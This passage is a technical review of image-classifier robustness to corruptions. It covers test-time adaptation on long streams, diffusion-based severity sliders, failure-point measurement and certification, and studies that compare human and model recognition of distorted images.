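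On the joined stream, CoTTA and ETA look like clear improvements, but both collapse on CCC. ETA's results also depend on corruption strength. It beats the unadapted network by 7 points on CCC-Easy but falls 16 points below it on CCC-Medium, although the two streams are equally long and gradual. A researcher who tested only one difficulty level could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

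Among the methods that keep changing the network's weights, only EATA was more accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50 at all three difficulties. With ViT-B/16, however, EATA lowered accuracy on CCC-Medium from 42.0% to 38.5%, although it raised accuracy on the joined stream from 40.1% to 44.4%.

Tests on small images can miss collapse. Tent had not collapsed on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million images, which supports Hendrycks and Dietterich's early warning about drawing conclusions from 32×32-pixel images.

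RDumb, the last row of the table, is the baseline that Press and colleagues proposed, and it beat all the more elaborate methods. It runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. Resetting does little harm because ETA adapts fast. On the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The choice of interval also made little difference on those corruptions, where accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches.

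These results are strong evidence that short tests with fresh starts missed a serious weakness, but weaker evidence about the effect of the number of severity levels. CCC differs from the joined stream in length, smoothness and its use of paired corruptions, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Length is probably the main cause of ETA's different results, because CCC-Medium at its middle speed is about as difficult as the joined stream and changes at about the same rate. The 20 strengths make the drift smooth, but because CCC holds difficulty steady, it can't show at what strength a given model starts to fail.

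### Better-timed resets

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many of these methods in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. Their results for ETA with regular resets (49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8% on the three difficulty levels) almost match the earlier ones, but their results without resets differ widely. ETA averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, compared with 1.1% earlier, and EATA averaged 0.8% on CCC-Hard, compared with 8.7% earlier. The new EATA figure is below that of the unadapted network.

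Implementation details may explain the difference for EATA. Press and colleagues calculated its penalty from images in the stream, whereas the official version uses clean ImageNet images. When they tried a weaker penalty, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 3.8%. Small differences can build up over millions of updates, but regular resets erase them, so it makes sense that the reset baseline was the easiest to reproduce.

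Regular resets also erase useful learning. Lim and colleagues instead track how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its own running average, their method resets only the layers nearest the output, and it resets more of them when the concentration is worse. They added it to ROID, an adaptation method that already resists collapse. On CCC-Hard, ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with regular resets and 22.2% with the new method. On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, the new method improved on ROID by only 1.5 and 2.3 points. Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a small part of a separate CCC-Hard run, which may have helped it most on CCC-Hard.

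They also randomized the length of each corruption stage, since weather does not change on a fixed schedule. In the one ordering they tested on CCC-Hard, regular resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% under the fixed schedule but lowered it slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, with random lengths. A fixed schedule can therefore favour a method, much as a fixed set of corruption strengths can.

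*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar advantage for well-timed resets on shorter streams of a million images. Resetting the network after an abrupt change in its uncertainty raised average accuracy on CCC-Medium from 41.6% to 44.2%. The gain was almost 6 percentage points where the corruptions changed fastest and half a point where they changed slowest.

### Snow and paint on a slider

CCC varies the strength of simple filters. In CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues varied the strength of changes that are hard to write as a filter, such as snow settling on an object. They used a diffusion model, which generates a picture from a text description by removing random noise step by step.

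For each change they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the diffusion model's weights. The new weights are

$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\mathrm{adapter}}$$

where θ is the original set and *s* is the position of the slider. At *s* = 0 the model draws an ordinary picture. Raising *s* while keeping the same random starting noise gives nearly the same scene with more snow. Dünkel and colleagues switch the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps, when the layout has largely settled, so that the object keeps its shape.

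The benchmark has 14 such changes. Eight are styles, including cartoon, painting, pencil sketch and tattoo, and six are weather or air conditions, including snow, rain, fog and sandstorm. Each of the 100 ImageNet classes has its own adapter for each change, so the same slider position may add more snow to a picture of a dog than to one of a truck. Similarly, one ImageNet-C setting damages some photographs more than others.

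The sliders vary strength continuously, but the published dataset has only five preset strengths, the same number as ImageNet-C. Its 192,168 images are divided into six groups of 32,028, one for each strength and one with no change applied. The researchers also released the sliders, which can generate images at other strengths.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking often depends on how strongly the images are changed. The clearest case is painting style. A standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other designs when the style was slight, but more when it was strong. For cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. An average over all changes and strengths does not show ViT's advantage under slight painting style. By that measure, ViT had a relative corruption error of 0.93, the worst of the five main designs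 they compared, while the best, VMamba, had 0.57.

Two models count as tied if their one-standard-error intervals overlap. This rule is lenient about declaring a difference, since two equally good models would look different about one time in six if the errors were independent. It could produce some false changes in rank, but it is unlikely to explain why a model starts ahead of its rivals and ends behind them.

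The painting result is better evidence against averaging results over strengths than against using preset strengths, because a few separate results were enough to show that the models' ranking changed.

### Where a classifier first fails

CNS-Bench also records a failure point for each picture, defined as

$$s_{\mathrm{fail}}=\min\{s : f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

Here *X*(*s*) is the picture at slider position *s*, *c* is the correct class and *f* is the classifier. The failure point is the lowest strength at which the classifier gets that picture wrong. If it is right at strengths 1 and 2, wrong at 3, right at 4 and wrong at 5, its failure point is 3. An average over the five strengths would count the correct answer at 4, although someone relying on the classifier would already have seen it fail at 3.

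Counting the failure points at each strength shows whether a classifier fails gradually or suddenly. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but under cartoon style most occurred around a slider position of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that many pictures may cross into ImageNet's "comic book" class at that point. The pattern can also depend on the classifier. For painting style, failures rose gradually for DeiT3, a vision transformer with a more modern training method, but jumped at 1.5 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

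The dataset's preset strengths limit how precisely it can locate a sudden failure, just as ImageNet-C's levels do. An apparent jump in error at strength 1.5 may be a gradual rise from the previous strength, and checking would require using the sliders to generate new images at strengths between the two.

A strong adapter can change a generated image so much that it no longer shows the class, in which case the generator is at fault for the misclassification. Dünkel and colleagues removed such images with an automatic filter that compares each image with its text description and its unchanged version. On a human-labelled set, the filter caught 88% of the bad images and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. A later check with human participants found that about 1% of the images in the benchmark were bad.

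Even the unchanged generated images differ from photographs. ResNet-50 recognised 68% of those from the standard diffusion model, and 74% after the researchers tuned the model's class descriptions to ImageNet. They warn that errors may come from this difference, or from associations in the generator's training data, such as a background that often appears with snow.

A comparison with real weather photographs gives mixed support. A ResNet-50 trained on the photographs stayed near 95% accuracy on generated weather up to a slider position of 1.5, but its accuracy declined at 2.0 and above. Fog reduced accuracy the most. The model was less accurate on the real bad-weather photographs than on the generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real set, such as image quality and size, but the comparison can't rule out that the generated weather is also easier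 to classify.

### The smallest noise that causes an error

For noise, researchers can search for the failure point directly. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, drew one random pattern of Gaussian noise for each image and increased its strength until the network made a mistake. They recorded the size of the smallest noise that caused an error:

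$$\epsilon^{*}=\mathrm{median}\,\lVert\delta_{\min}\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the length of the noise pattern, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The median is over the test images, so half of them fail at or below this size. The median is close to the strength at which accuracy falls to 50%, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2017.

Rusak and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with two others, one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained with their own method, ANT, on noise learned to be harmful. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so dividing ε\* by the square root of that number, about 388, gives the typical change to each value. The last column comes from their average accuracies with and without the noise corruptions.

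| Training | Median smallest noise (ε\*) | Typical change per value, 0–1 scale | Accuracy on ImageNet-C's three noises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 0.10 | 27 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 0.19 | 59 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 0.35 | 65 |

The two noise-trained networks are only 6 points apart on ImageNet-C's noises, but the second tolerates 1.8 times as much noise. The benchmark understates the difference because its noise range ends too soon. Its strongest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38, and clipping pixel values to the valid brightness range makes the actual change to the image smaller than σ suggests. A typical change of 0.35 therefore probably requires a σ above 0.38. If so, ANT still classifies more than half the images correctly at level 5, and no average over the five levels could show where its accuracy drops below half.

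The median also gives no information about the images that fail under very light noise. The search follows only one noise pattern per image, and another pattern of the same size might cause an error sooner.

### Why testing more levels cannot prove safety

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, looked for failure points under haze, blur and changes in contrast. Their haze formula blends each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

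$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon\,C$$

At ε = 0 the picture is clear, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. A quick method for finding the failure point repeatedly halves the range, starting at 0.5. It moves up if the classifier is right and down if it is wrong, and stops after nine halvings, when the failure point is known to within 0.002. The search found another change in ranking on German speed-limit signs. The most accurate of six networks on clear pictures (98.8%) fell behind a similar network once the haze density passed about 0.7. Because this haze comes from a simple formula, flaws in generated images cannot explain the reordering.

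Paterson and colleagues point out that the search can miss failures. A classifier that is right at 0.5 may still be wrong at 0.3, which the search never tests. Any list of levels has the same problem. A classifier that is right at haze densities of 0.4 and 0.6 may be wrong at 0.5, and adding a test at 0.5 still leaves untested densities on each side of it. Because a range contains infinitely many densities, a classifier could in principle be right at every tested one and wrong at all the others.

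Closing the gaps between tested levels requires a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change, which results at those levels alone don't provide. Suppose the classifier's score for the right class leads the next-best score by 0.3 at some density, and it can be proved that this lead changes by at most 2 per unit of density. The classifier then stays correct at densities within 0.15 of that one, and a finite number of tests can cover the whole range.

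Paterson and colleagues also used a formal method that does not test haze densities one at a time. They gave a solver a set of constraints: the haze formula, the network's calculations, and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If the constraints have no solution for densities from 0 to some limit, no haze in that range can change the answer. They did this for 30 pictures and two small networks that were 82% and 85% accurate. For every picture tested with both methods, the solver and the quick search gave the same failure point. This is encouraging for quick searches on smooth changes such as haze, but results from networks this small are weak evidence about large ones.

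### A guarantee for every blur in a range

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to give such guarantees for ImageNet classifiers. The method certifies a "smoothed" classifier rather than the original network. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly changed copies of the picture, runs the original network on each and returns the most likely answer.

For example, let α be the squared radius of a Gaussian blur. Blurring by α and then by β gives the same picture as blurring once by α + β. If someone has already blurred a picture by α, the smoothed classifier therefore receives the same random blurs as before, each increased by α.

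Suppose that the random blurs follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which small values are the most common, and that a share *p* of the answers for the original picture are right. Shifting the distribution by α makes any given blur at most $e^{\alpha/m}$ times as likely as it was. The share of wrong answers, 1 − *p*, can grow by no more than that factor. The right class keeps its majority as long as the result is below one half, which means for every

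$$\alpha<m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With *m* = 10 and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers every blur with a squared radius up to 39. The guarantee follows from the shape of the distribution, so it doesn't require testing each blur.

In practice *p* is an estimate. For blur, brightness and contrast, Li and colleagues tested 100,000 random copies of each picture and used a lower bound for *p* that allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee is statistical, unlike the solver's proof for haze.

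Rotation is harder because turning a picture twice by 15 degrees does not give exactly the same pixels as turning it once by 30. Li and colleagues test many angles and calculate an upper limit on how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles. If the smoothed classifier is robust to a change of that size at each tested angle, the result holds for every angle in the range.

The table gives their results, in per cent, on 500 ImageNet test pictures. A picture counts as certified only if the classifier's answer is right and provably stays the same over the entire range. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker searches the range for a setting that causes an error.

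| Change and range | Certified | Smoothed classifier, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |

For blur and brightness, the certified share is within about a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so the proof understates robustness only slightly. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on clean pictures, but an attack combining contrast and brightness changes fooled it on every picture it had classified correctly. Part of the difference between the ordinary and smoothed networks comes from training, since Li and colleagues trained theirs on changed images. For rotation, the smoothed classifier is hardly more robust in practice than the ordinary one, and its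 main advantage is the proof.

Requiring a correct answer over a whole range is far stricter than averaging over it. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 pieces and, for each of 100 handwritten digits, tried to prove that the network classified the digit correctly throughout each piece. It succeeded for 82.1% of the pieces, but only 15% of the digits passed on all 200. The network may still be correct on a piece that fails, because the method may be too conservative to prove it.

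In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend such proofs to ranges of camera movement, including changes of angle and position. They derive a formula for each pixel's value as the camera moves and enclose it between straight-line limits that a verification program can handle. Their method was up to 89% faster than an earlier one, and its limits were up to 7% tighter. They applied it to a network that judges whether a runway is visible and found that camera movement could make the network fail. The method assumes a mostly flat subject, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it.

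*veriFIRE* (2026) verifies a wildfire detector over a range of blur. The camera manufacturer's blur formula was too complex for the verification program, so the researchers trained a small neural network to approximate it and verified that network together with the detector. The proof therefore covers only the approximation, whose measured error they argue is negligible next to the sensor's own noise.

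## Web-trained classifiers and the comparison with people (2021–2026)

A failure point shows how much damage a classifier can tolerate, but not whether a person would do better. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of 2019 subhuman without testing people on ImageNet-C. Three later groups tested people and networks on the same kinds of damaged images. The 2021 and 2025 studies found that the best models matched or beat people, while the 2024 study found people still ahead. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of images. People still do better on blur, and models do much better when something covers most of the object.

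### Seventeen sets of altered images

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of images. They adapted twelve sets from the 2018 comparison with people, including those for uniform noise, low contrast, blur and rotation. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures repainted in artistic styles, and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

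People completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. As in 2018, they saw each image for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of 16 everyday classes. Several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image.

Some of their results, averaged over the 17 sets:

| Model | Training images (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
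| Noisy Student | 300 | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, more data | 14 | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 1 | 70.6 | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50, more data (SWSL) | 940 | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 1 | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 43.4 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student, trained partly on labels assigned by another network, beat the human average by a wide margin. The version of the vision transformer ViT-L trained on more data also beat it, and CLIP, trained on web images and their captions, came close. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, but less accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict and blur.

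The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points when trained on 940 million images, although its training method changed too. Adversarial training, which uses image changes tailored to fool the network, did not help. The stronger this training was, the less accurate the network was on randomly corrupted images.

Geirhos and colleagues left out the easiest condition in each graded set and every condition in which people's average accuracy was below 20%. In the contrast set, for example, they dropped the unchanged images and the two lowest contrast settings, 3% and 1%. The models' lead therefore does not come from images that people could not recognise at all.

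The last column of the table measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. If $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures. If they actually agree in this way on 76%, κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could be, 0.08 ÷ 0.32, or 0.25. A κ of 1 means they get exactly the same pictures right and wrong. Noisy Student had the best accuracy, but its errors were less like people's than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. A model can therefore be more accurate than people without recognising objects the way they do.

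The researchers again used a short viewing time to match a network's single pass through an image, and warn that people might score higher if they could look longer.

### People over the whole range of visual change

Shen and colleagues ran the human part of their VCR study on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The 7,718 participants viewed each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 classes. They gave about 50,000 answers on original images and 70,000 on images corrupted in one of 14 ways. The researchers compared the human accuracy curves with those of 21 networks, including CLIP and the largest DINOv2.

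A single ratio of two areas would hide where one curve lies above the other, so they defined two indices. Let *h*(*v*) be people's performance at visual change *v*, and *m*(*v*) the model's. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how closely the model matches people:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,h(v)-m(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}$$

It subtracts the area by which people lead, as a share of the whole area under the human curve. An HMRI of 1 means that the model is at least as good as people at every amount of visual change. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far the model exceeds them:

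$$\mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,m(v)-h(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 m(v)\,dv}$$

An MRSI of 0 means the model is never ahead. The accuracy curves of DeiT-B and DeiT-S cross under uniform noise, where DeiT-B had the higher HMRI and DeiT-S the higher MRSI.

No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The largest DINOv2 model, DeiT-B and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt came closest, and all three were more accurate than people at visual changes above about 0.85. They also reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency, meaning that corruption changed their answers no more often than it changed people's.

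Matching people on consistency means less than it appears to, because the measure favors networks. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human score compares one person's answer on the original with another person's answer on the corrupted copy. This lowers the human score because two people can disagree even about a clean picture, whereas a network always gives the same answer to an unchanged image. As a result, all 21 networks were more consistent than people when the visual change was small.

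The largest gap in accuracy was on blur. The published figures for ResNet-50 give an idea of its size. It follows from the two definitions that

$$\frac{\text{VCR of the model}}{\text{VCR of people}}=\frac{\mathrm{HMRI}}{1-\mathrm{MRSI}}$$

so the human scores in this table can be calculated from the model's:

| Corruption | People, VCR | ResNet-50, VCR | ResNet-50, HMRI | HMRI after retraining |
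|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Glass blur | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Even after training on glass blur, ResNet-50, a standard network from the ImageNet era, covered only about three quarters of the area under the human curve. The gap was smaller for the best vision transformers.

People's accuracy curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were their curves for five kinds of blur. Most networks, by contrast, came closer to people under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues suggest saving money by reusing human results within each group of corruptions. This seems reasonable for a rough comparison, although failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

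They conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2021.

### Has the training data already included the test?

A classifier trained on ImageNet has seen few blurred or noisy photographs, so ImageNet-C tests it on unfamiliar images. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that these collections already contain ImageNet-C's corruptions. A good score could then reflect training on similar images instead of an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

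They offer three kinds of evidence, all using LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images resembling all four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. The search shows that such images are present, but not how common they are or how much they help.

Second, they argue that scores on ImageNet-C have flattened. They rebuilt the benchmark with 16 broad classes and tested the same models on it and on their own new distortions. Strong models scored similarly on ImageNet-C but differed widely on the new set. DINOv3's result also suggests that little room for improvement remains, since its error rate on ImageNet-C is only a few points higher than on clean images. But a model could score well either because it learned from similar examples or because it became more robust in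 general, and the benchmark's difficulty alone doesn't show which. The designers also made the new distortions hard on purpose.

For the third, they measured how far each test set lies from LAION, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained network, here a version of CLIP, turns every image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the mean μ and the spread Σ of those numbers in two collections:

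$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0. ImageNet-C's distance from LAION is about 40, and the new set's is about 70. This supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar, but stronger distortions of a familiar kind could also increase the distance. ImageNet-C's distance also includes ordinary differences between ImageNet's photographs and web images.

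A direct test would be to train one model on web images and another on the same images with the blurred and noisy ones removed. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar test for artistic style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They trained CLIP models on subsets of LAION that exclude the styles in the test sets, and found that training examples in the same style accounted for a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed CLIP's robustness on new photographs and sketches almost entirely to its training images, with little or no contribution from the captions. Both results make the argument about corruptions more plausible, but neither study removed corrupted images from the training data.

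### LAION-C: six artificial distortions

If the web contains every realistic corruption, a test of unfamiliar ones has to be artificial. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they considered very unlikely to occur in web images:

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | tiles 4 pixels wide | tiles 28 pixels wide |
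| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions, by 8% of image width | 20 regions, by 200% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short bent lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other pictures | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
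| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a 14 × 14 grid | by 50 steps | by 150–255 steps |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic numbers as the size of the grid, but the caption calls them tile sizes, and only that reading makes the higher levels harder.)

The benchmark applies six distortions at five levels to 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 classes, for a total of 131,040 images. Researchers have begun to use the distortions in other work, such as *Back to Source* (2026), a study of test-time adaptation.

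LAION-C keeps the five fixed levels of ImageNet-C but sets them by a stated criterion. Its designers wanted accuracy to fall from nearly perfect at the easiest level to chance at the hardest, as in experiments on human vision. They adjusted the hardest level until either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, did no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes.

The range depends on which model is tested. A larger transformer, ViT-H, was still 47.1% accurate on level 5 of the glitched images and 56.6% accurate on level 5 of the luminance checkerboard. Level 1 is not always mild, since stickers hide about 66% of the object at that level, compared with about 92% at level 5.

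To check that the harder images still contained enough information, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-H on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its level-5 accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines and from 14.7% to 47.7% on mosaics. Images can therefore still contain plenty of information for a network to learn from at a level where people or an ordinary network are guessing. These gains also mean that training on the distortions will make the benchmark much less useful, as happened with ImageNet-C.

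Li and colleagues tested 58 models. Among 40 that were at least 60% accurate on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks order about 83% of pairs of models the same way. ImageNet-C still gives a fair idea of which models are robust to unfamiliar distortions, but it is much less reliable for models with similar scores.

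The researchers also report that LAION-C separates models better than other tests do, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with 10 for nine models trained on LAION. The 27 points probably include variation between severity levels, because four such models in the main results have averages between 36.4% and 57.3%, which are too close together to produce so large a standard deviation.

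### Where people and models led on LAION-C

Nineteen people each did 600 trials in the laboratory experiment, 11,400 in total. They viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. They practised on other distortions first and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G has the best overall score, and the last column gives the highest score for each distortion among the 18 models in the main results.

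| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Average of the six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

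The researchers conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. EVA-G's average supports this, but its lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, on which it averaged 77.2% and the best people 46.5%. On mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, the best people averaged 64.0% and EVA-G 57.7%. A benchmark with more distortions like these could have put people ahead.

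The "best person" score of 55.2% also combines several people's results, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions and the figure uses the top scorer on each. About six people saw each distortion, and each gave 300 answers, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The highest of six such scores tends to be partly luck. This favours the human side, so the models' large leads on shapes, stickers and brightness are more convincing.

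Training may explain some of those leads. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which resembles looking past stickers. BEiT-v2, a smaller family trained similarly, also did well on stickers, with 43.8% for its larger version, while none of the other image classifiers exceeded 25%. But the same model was only 11.8% accurate on geometric shapes, so practice with hidden parts does not help with every kind of covering.

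Models may also use the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, a model can still identify it from a patch of water. Li and colleagues think this is likely, and they found that models and people still made different mistakes. Using the background is reasonable, but it might fail when an object appears somewhere unusual.

A standard ResNet-50 was 19.9% accurate on LAION-C, compared with 67.5% for EVA-G. The benchmark's distortions are rare or absent on the web, so familiarity with them is unlikely to explain most of that difference. Prior exposure to similar corruptions probably inflates web-trained models' scores on ImageNet-C, but the best models have also become more robust to unfamiliar distortions.

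### Why the studies disagree

Neither viewing time nor the choice of observers explains why people outperformed networks in the VCR study but fell behind them in the LAION-C study, the two most recent experiments. People had 200 milliseconds to view each image in the VCR study and 2.5 seconds in the LAION-C study. The VCR study compared networks with average crowd workers, while the LAION-C study compared them with the best of a group of motivated students in a laboratory. Both differences should have favoured people in the LAION-C study.

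The type of damage explains much more. Six of the 14 corruptions in the VCR study are kinds of blur, compared with one of the 17 sets in 2021 and none of the six distortions in LAION-C. The studies that tested blur all found that people did better on it than the classifiers.

The VCR study tested 21 networks but did not include EVA or Noisy Student, even though Noisy Student was almost 10 points ahead of every other model in 2021. The study's finding that no network matched people therefore applies to those 21 networks, not to the best available in 2024.

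Researchers also used different standards for a match with people. Those in 2021 and 2025 mainly compared averages over selected conditions, whereas an HMRI of 1 requires a model to do as well as people at every level of visual change, from untouched images to ruined ones. A model with an HMRI of 0.98 and an MRSI of 0.05 falls short of that, even though its average is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 3% higher than people's. Shen and colleagues found that the best models trailed people over part of the range and led at the heavy end, which is compatible with a rough tie on average. The dispute over noise is therefore partly about whether a tie on average is good enough.

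How images are selected may even reverse a result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment by Ullman and others, who cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer name the object. At the step where people failed, their accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the machines' accuracy fell by only 0.14. This seemed to show a basic difference between human and machine vision. But when a machine selected the crops in a 2019 study by other researchers, a network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one. The two studies used different selection procedures, so their results are not exactly comparable. Corruption levels tuned to the limits of either people or machines could distort a comparison in the same way.

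### Ordering corruptions by how hard people find them

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* to put all the distortions on one scale. They used people as the reference because preset strengths are not comparable between distortions, and a scale based on one model's errors depends on that model.

They first convert each person's accuracy *p* into a logit, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The score for a distortion at one strength is then

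$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are the average logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. Suppose that people are 95% accurate on clean images and 80% accurate on blurred ones, and that the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.39, so the score is −3.1. Another distortion with the same score is about equally hard for people, whatever its setting in the code.

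The 65 conditions fell into four groups: those with almost no effect, those that were moderately hard, those that were very hard, and those too hard for people to do better than guess. Models usually beat people in the easiest group, but people often beat models under very hard blur. The mistakes of convolutional networks resembled people's more than those of vision transformers did on moderately hard images, but less on very hard ones.

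The scale is limited because only four people took part in each distorted condition, and all of them had 200 milliseconds. More time might make some distortions much easier and leave others unchanged, which would change their order on the scale.

### How much more time helps people

Extra time helps most with difficult pictures. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 98.0% of upright objects after 150 milliseconds and did no better with unlimited time. They recognised 69.8% of objects in unusual poses after 40 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that people recognised tiny fragments of pictures better with unlimited time than with two seconds. The LAION-C experiment, which allowed 2.5 seconds, may therefore still understate what people can do.

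*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* provides more direct evidence for corruptions. People traded speed against accuracy on images that were blurred, noisy or altered in colour. However, more time does not seem to make people's mistakes less like a network's. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* reports that ten networks agreed with people no better at short viewing times than at long ones. A time limit can therefore change whether people or networks score higher without making their mistakes more alike.

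Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much viewing conditions affect comparisons with newer models. Their 153 participants answered questions about pictures from ten existing tests, most of them in a version with two possible answers. These were not corruption tests, but the same people and pictures appeared under four conditions:

| Time with the picture | Question shown | Human accuracy (%) |
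|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | afterwards | 66.9 |
| 80 milliseconds | before and afterwards | 68.7 |
| as long as the person wanted | afterwards | 75.8 |
| as long as the person wanted | before and afterwards | 81.0 |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people under the first condition, but only six did under the last. The six include GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, but also the much older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Whether a model is reported as "better than people" can therefore depend on a detail of how the people were tested. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind, and only one of them stated a time limit for its human participants.

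Even with unlimited time, a measured human score can understate what people are able to do. On V\*, a test that often requires finding a small detail in a large picture, people reached 60.6% under the best condition, while the published human score is almost 99%. The participants could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see on their screens. The same problem could affect any comparison in which a network receives pixels that a person cannot make out.

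### Other results for newer models

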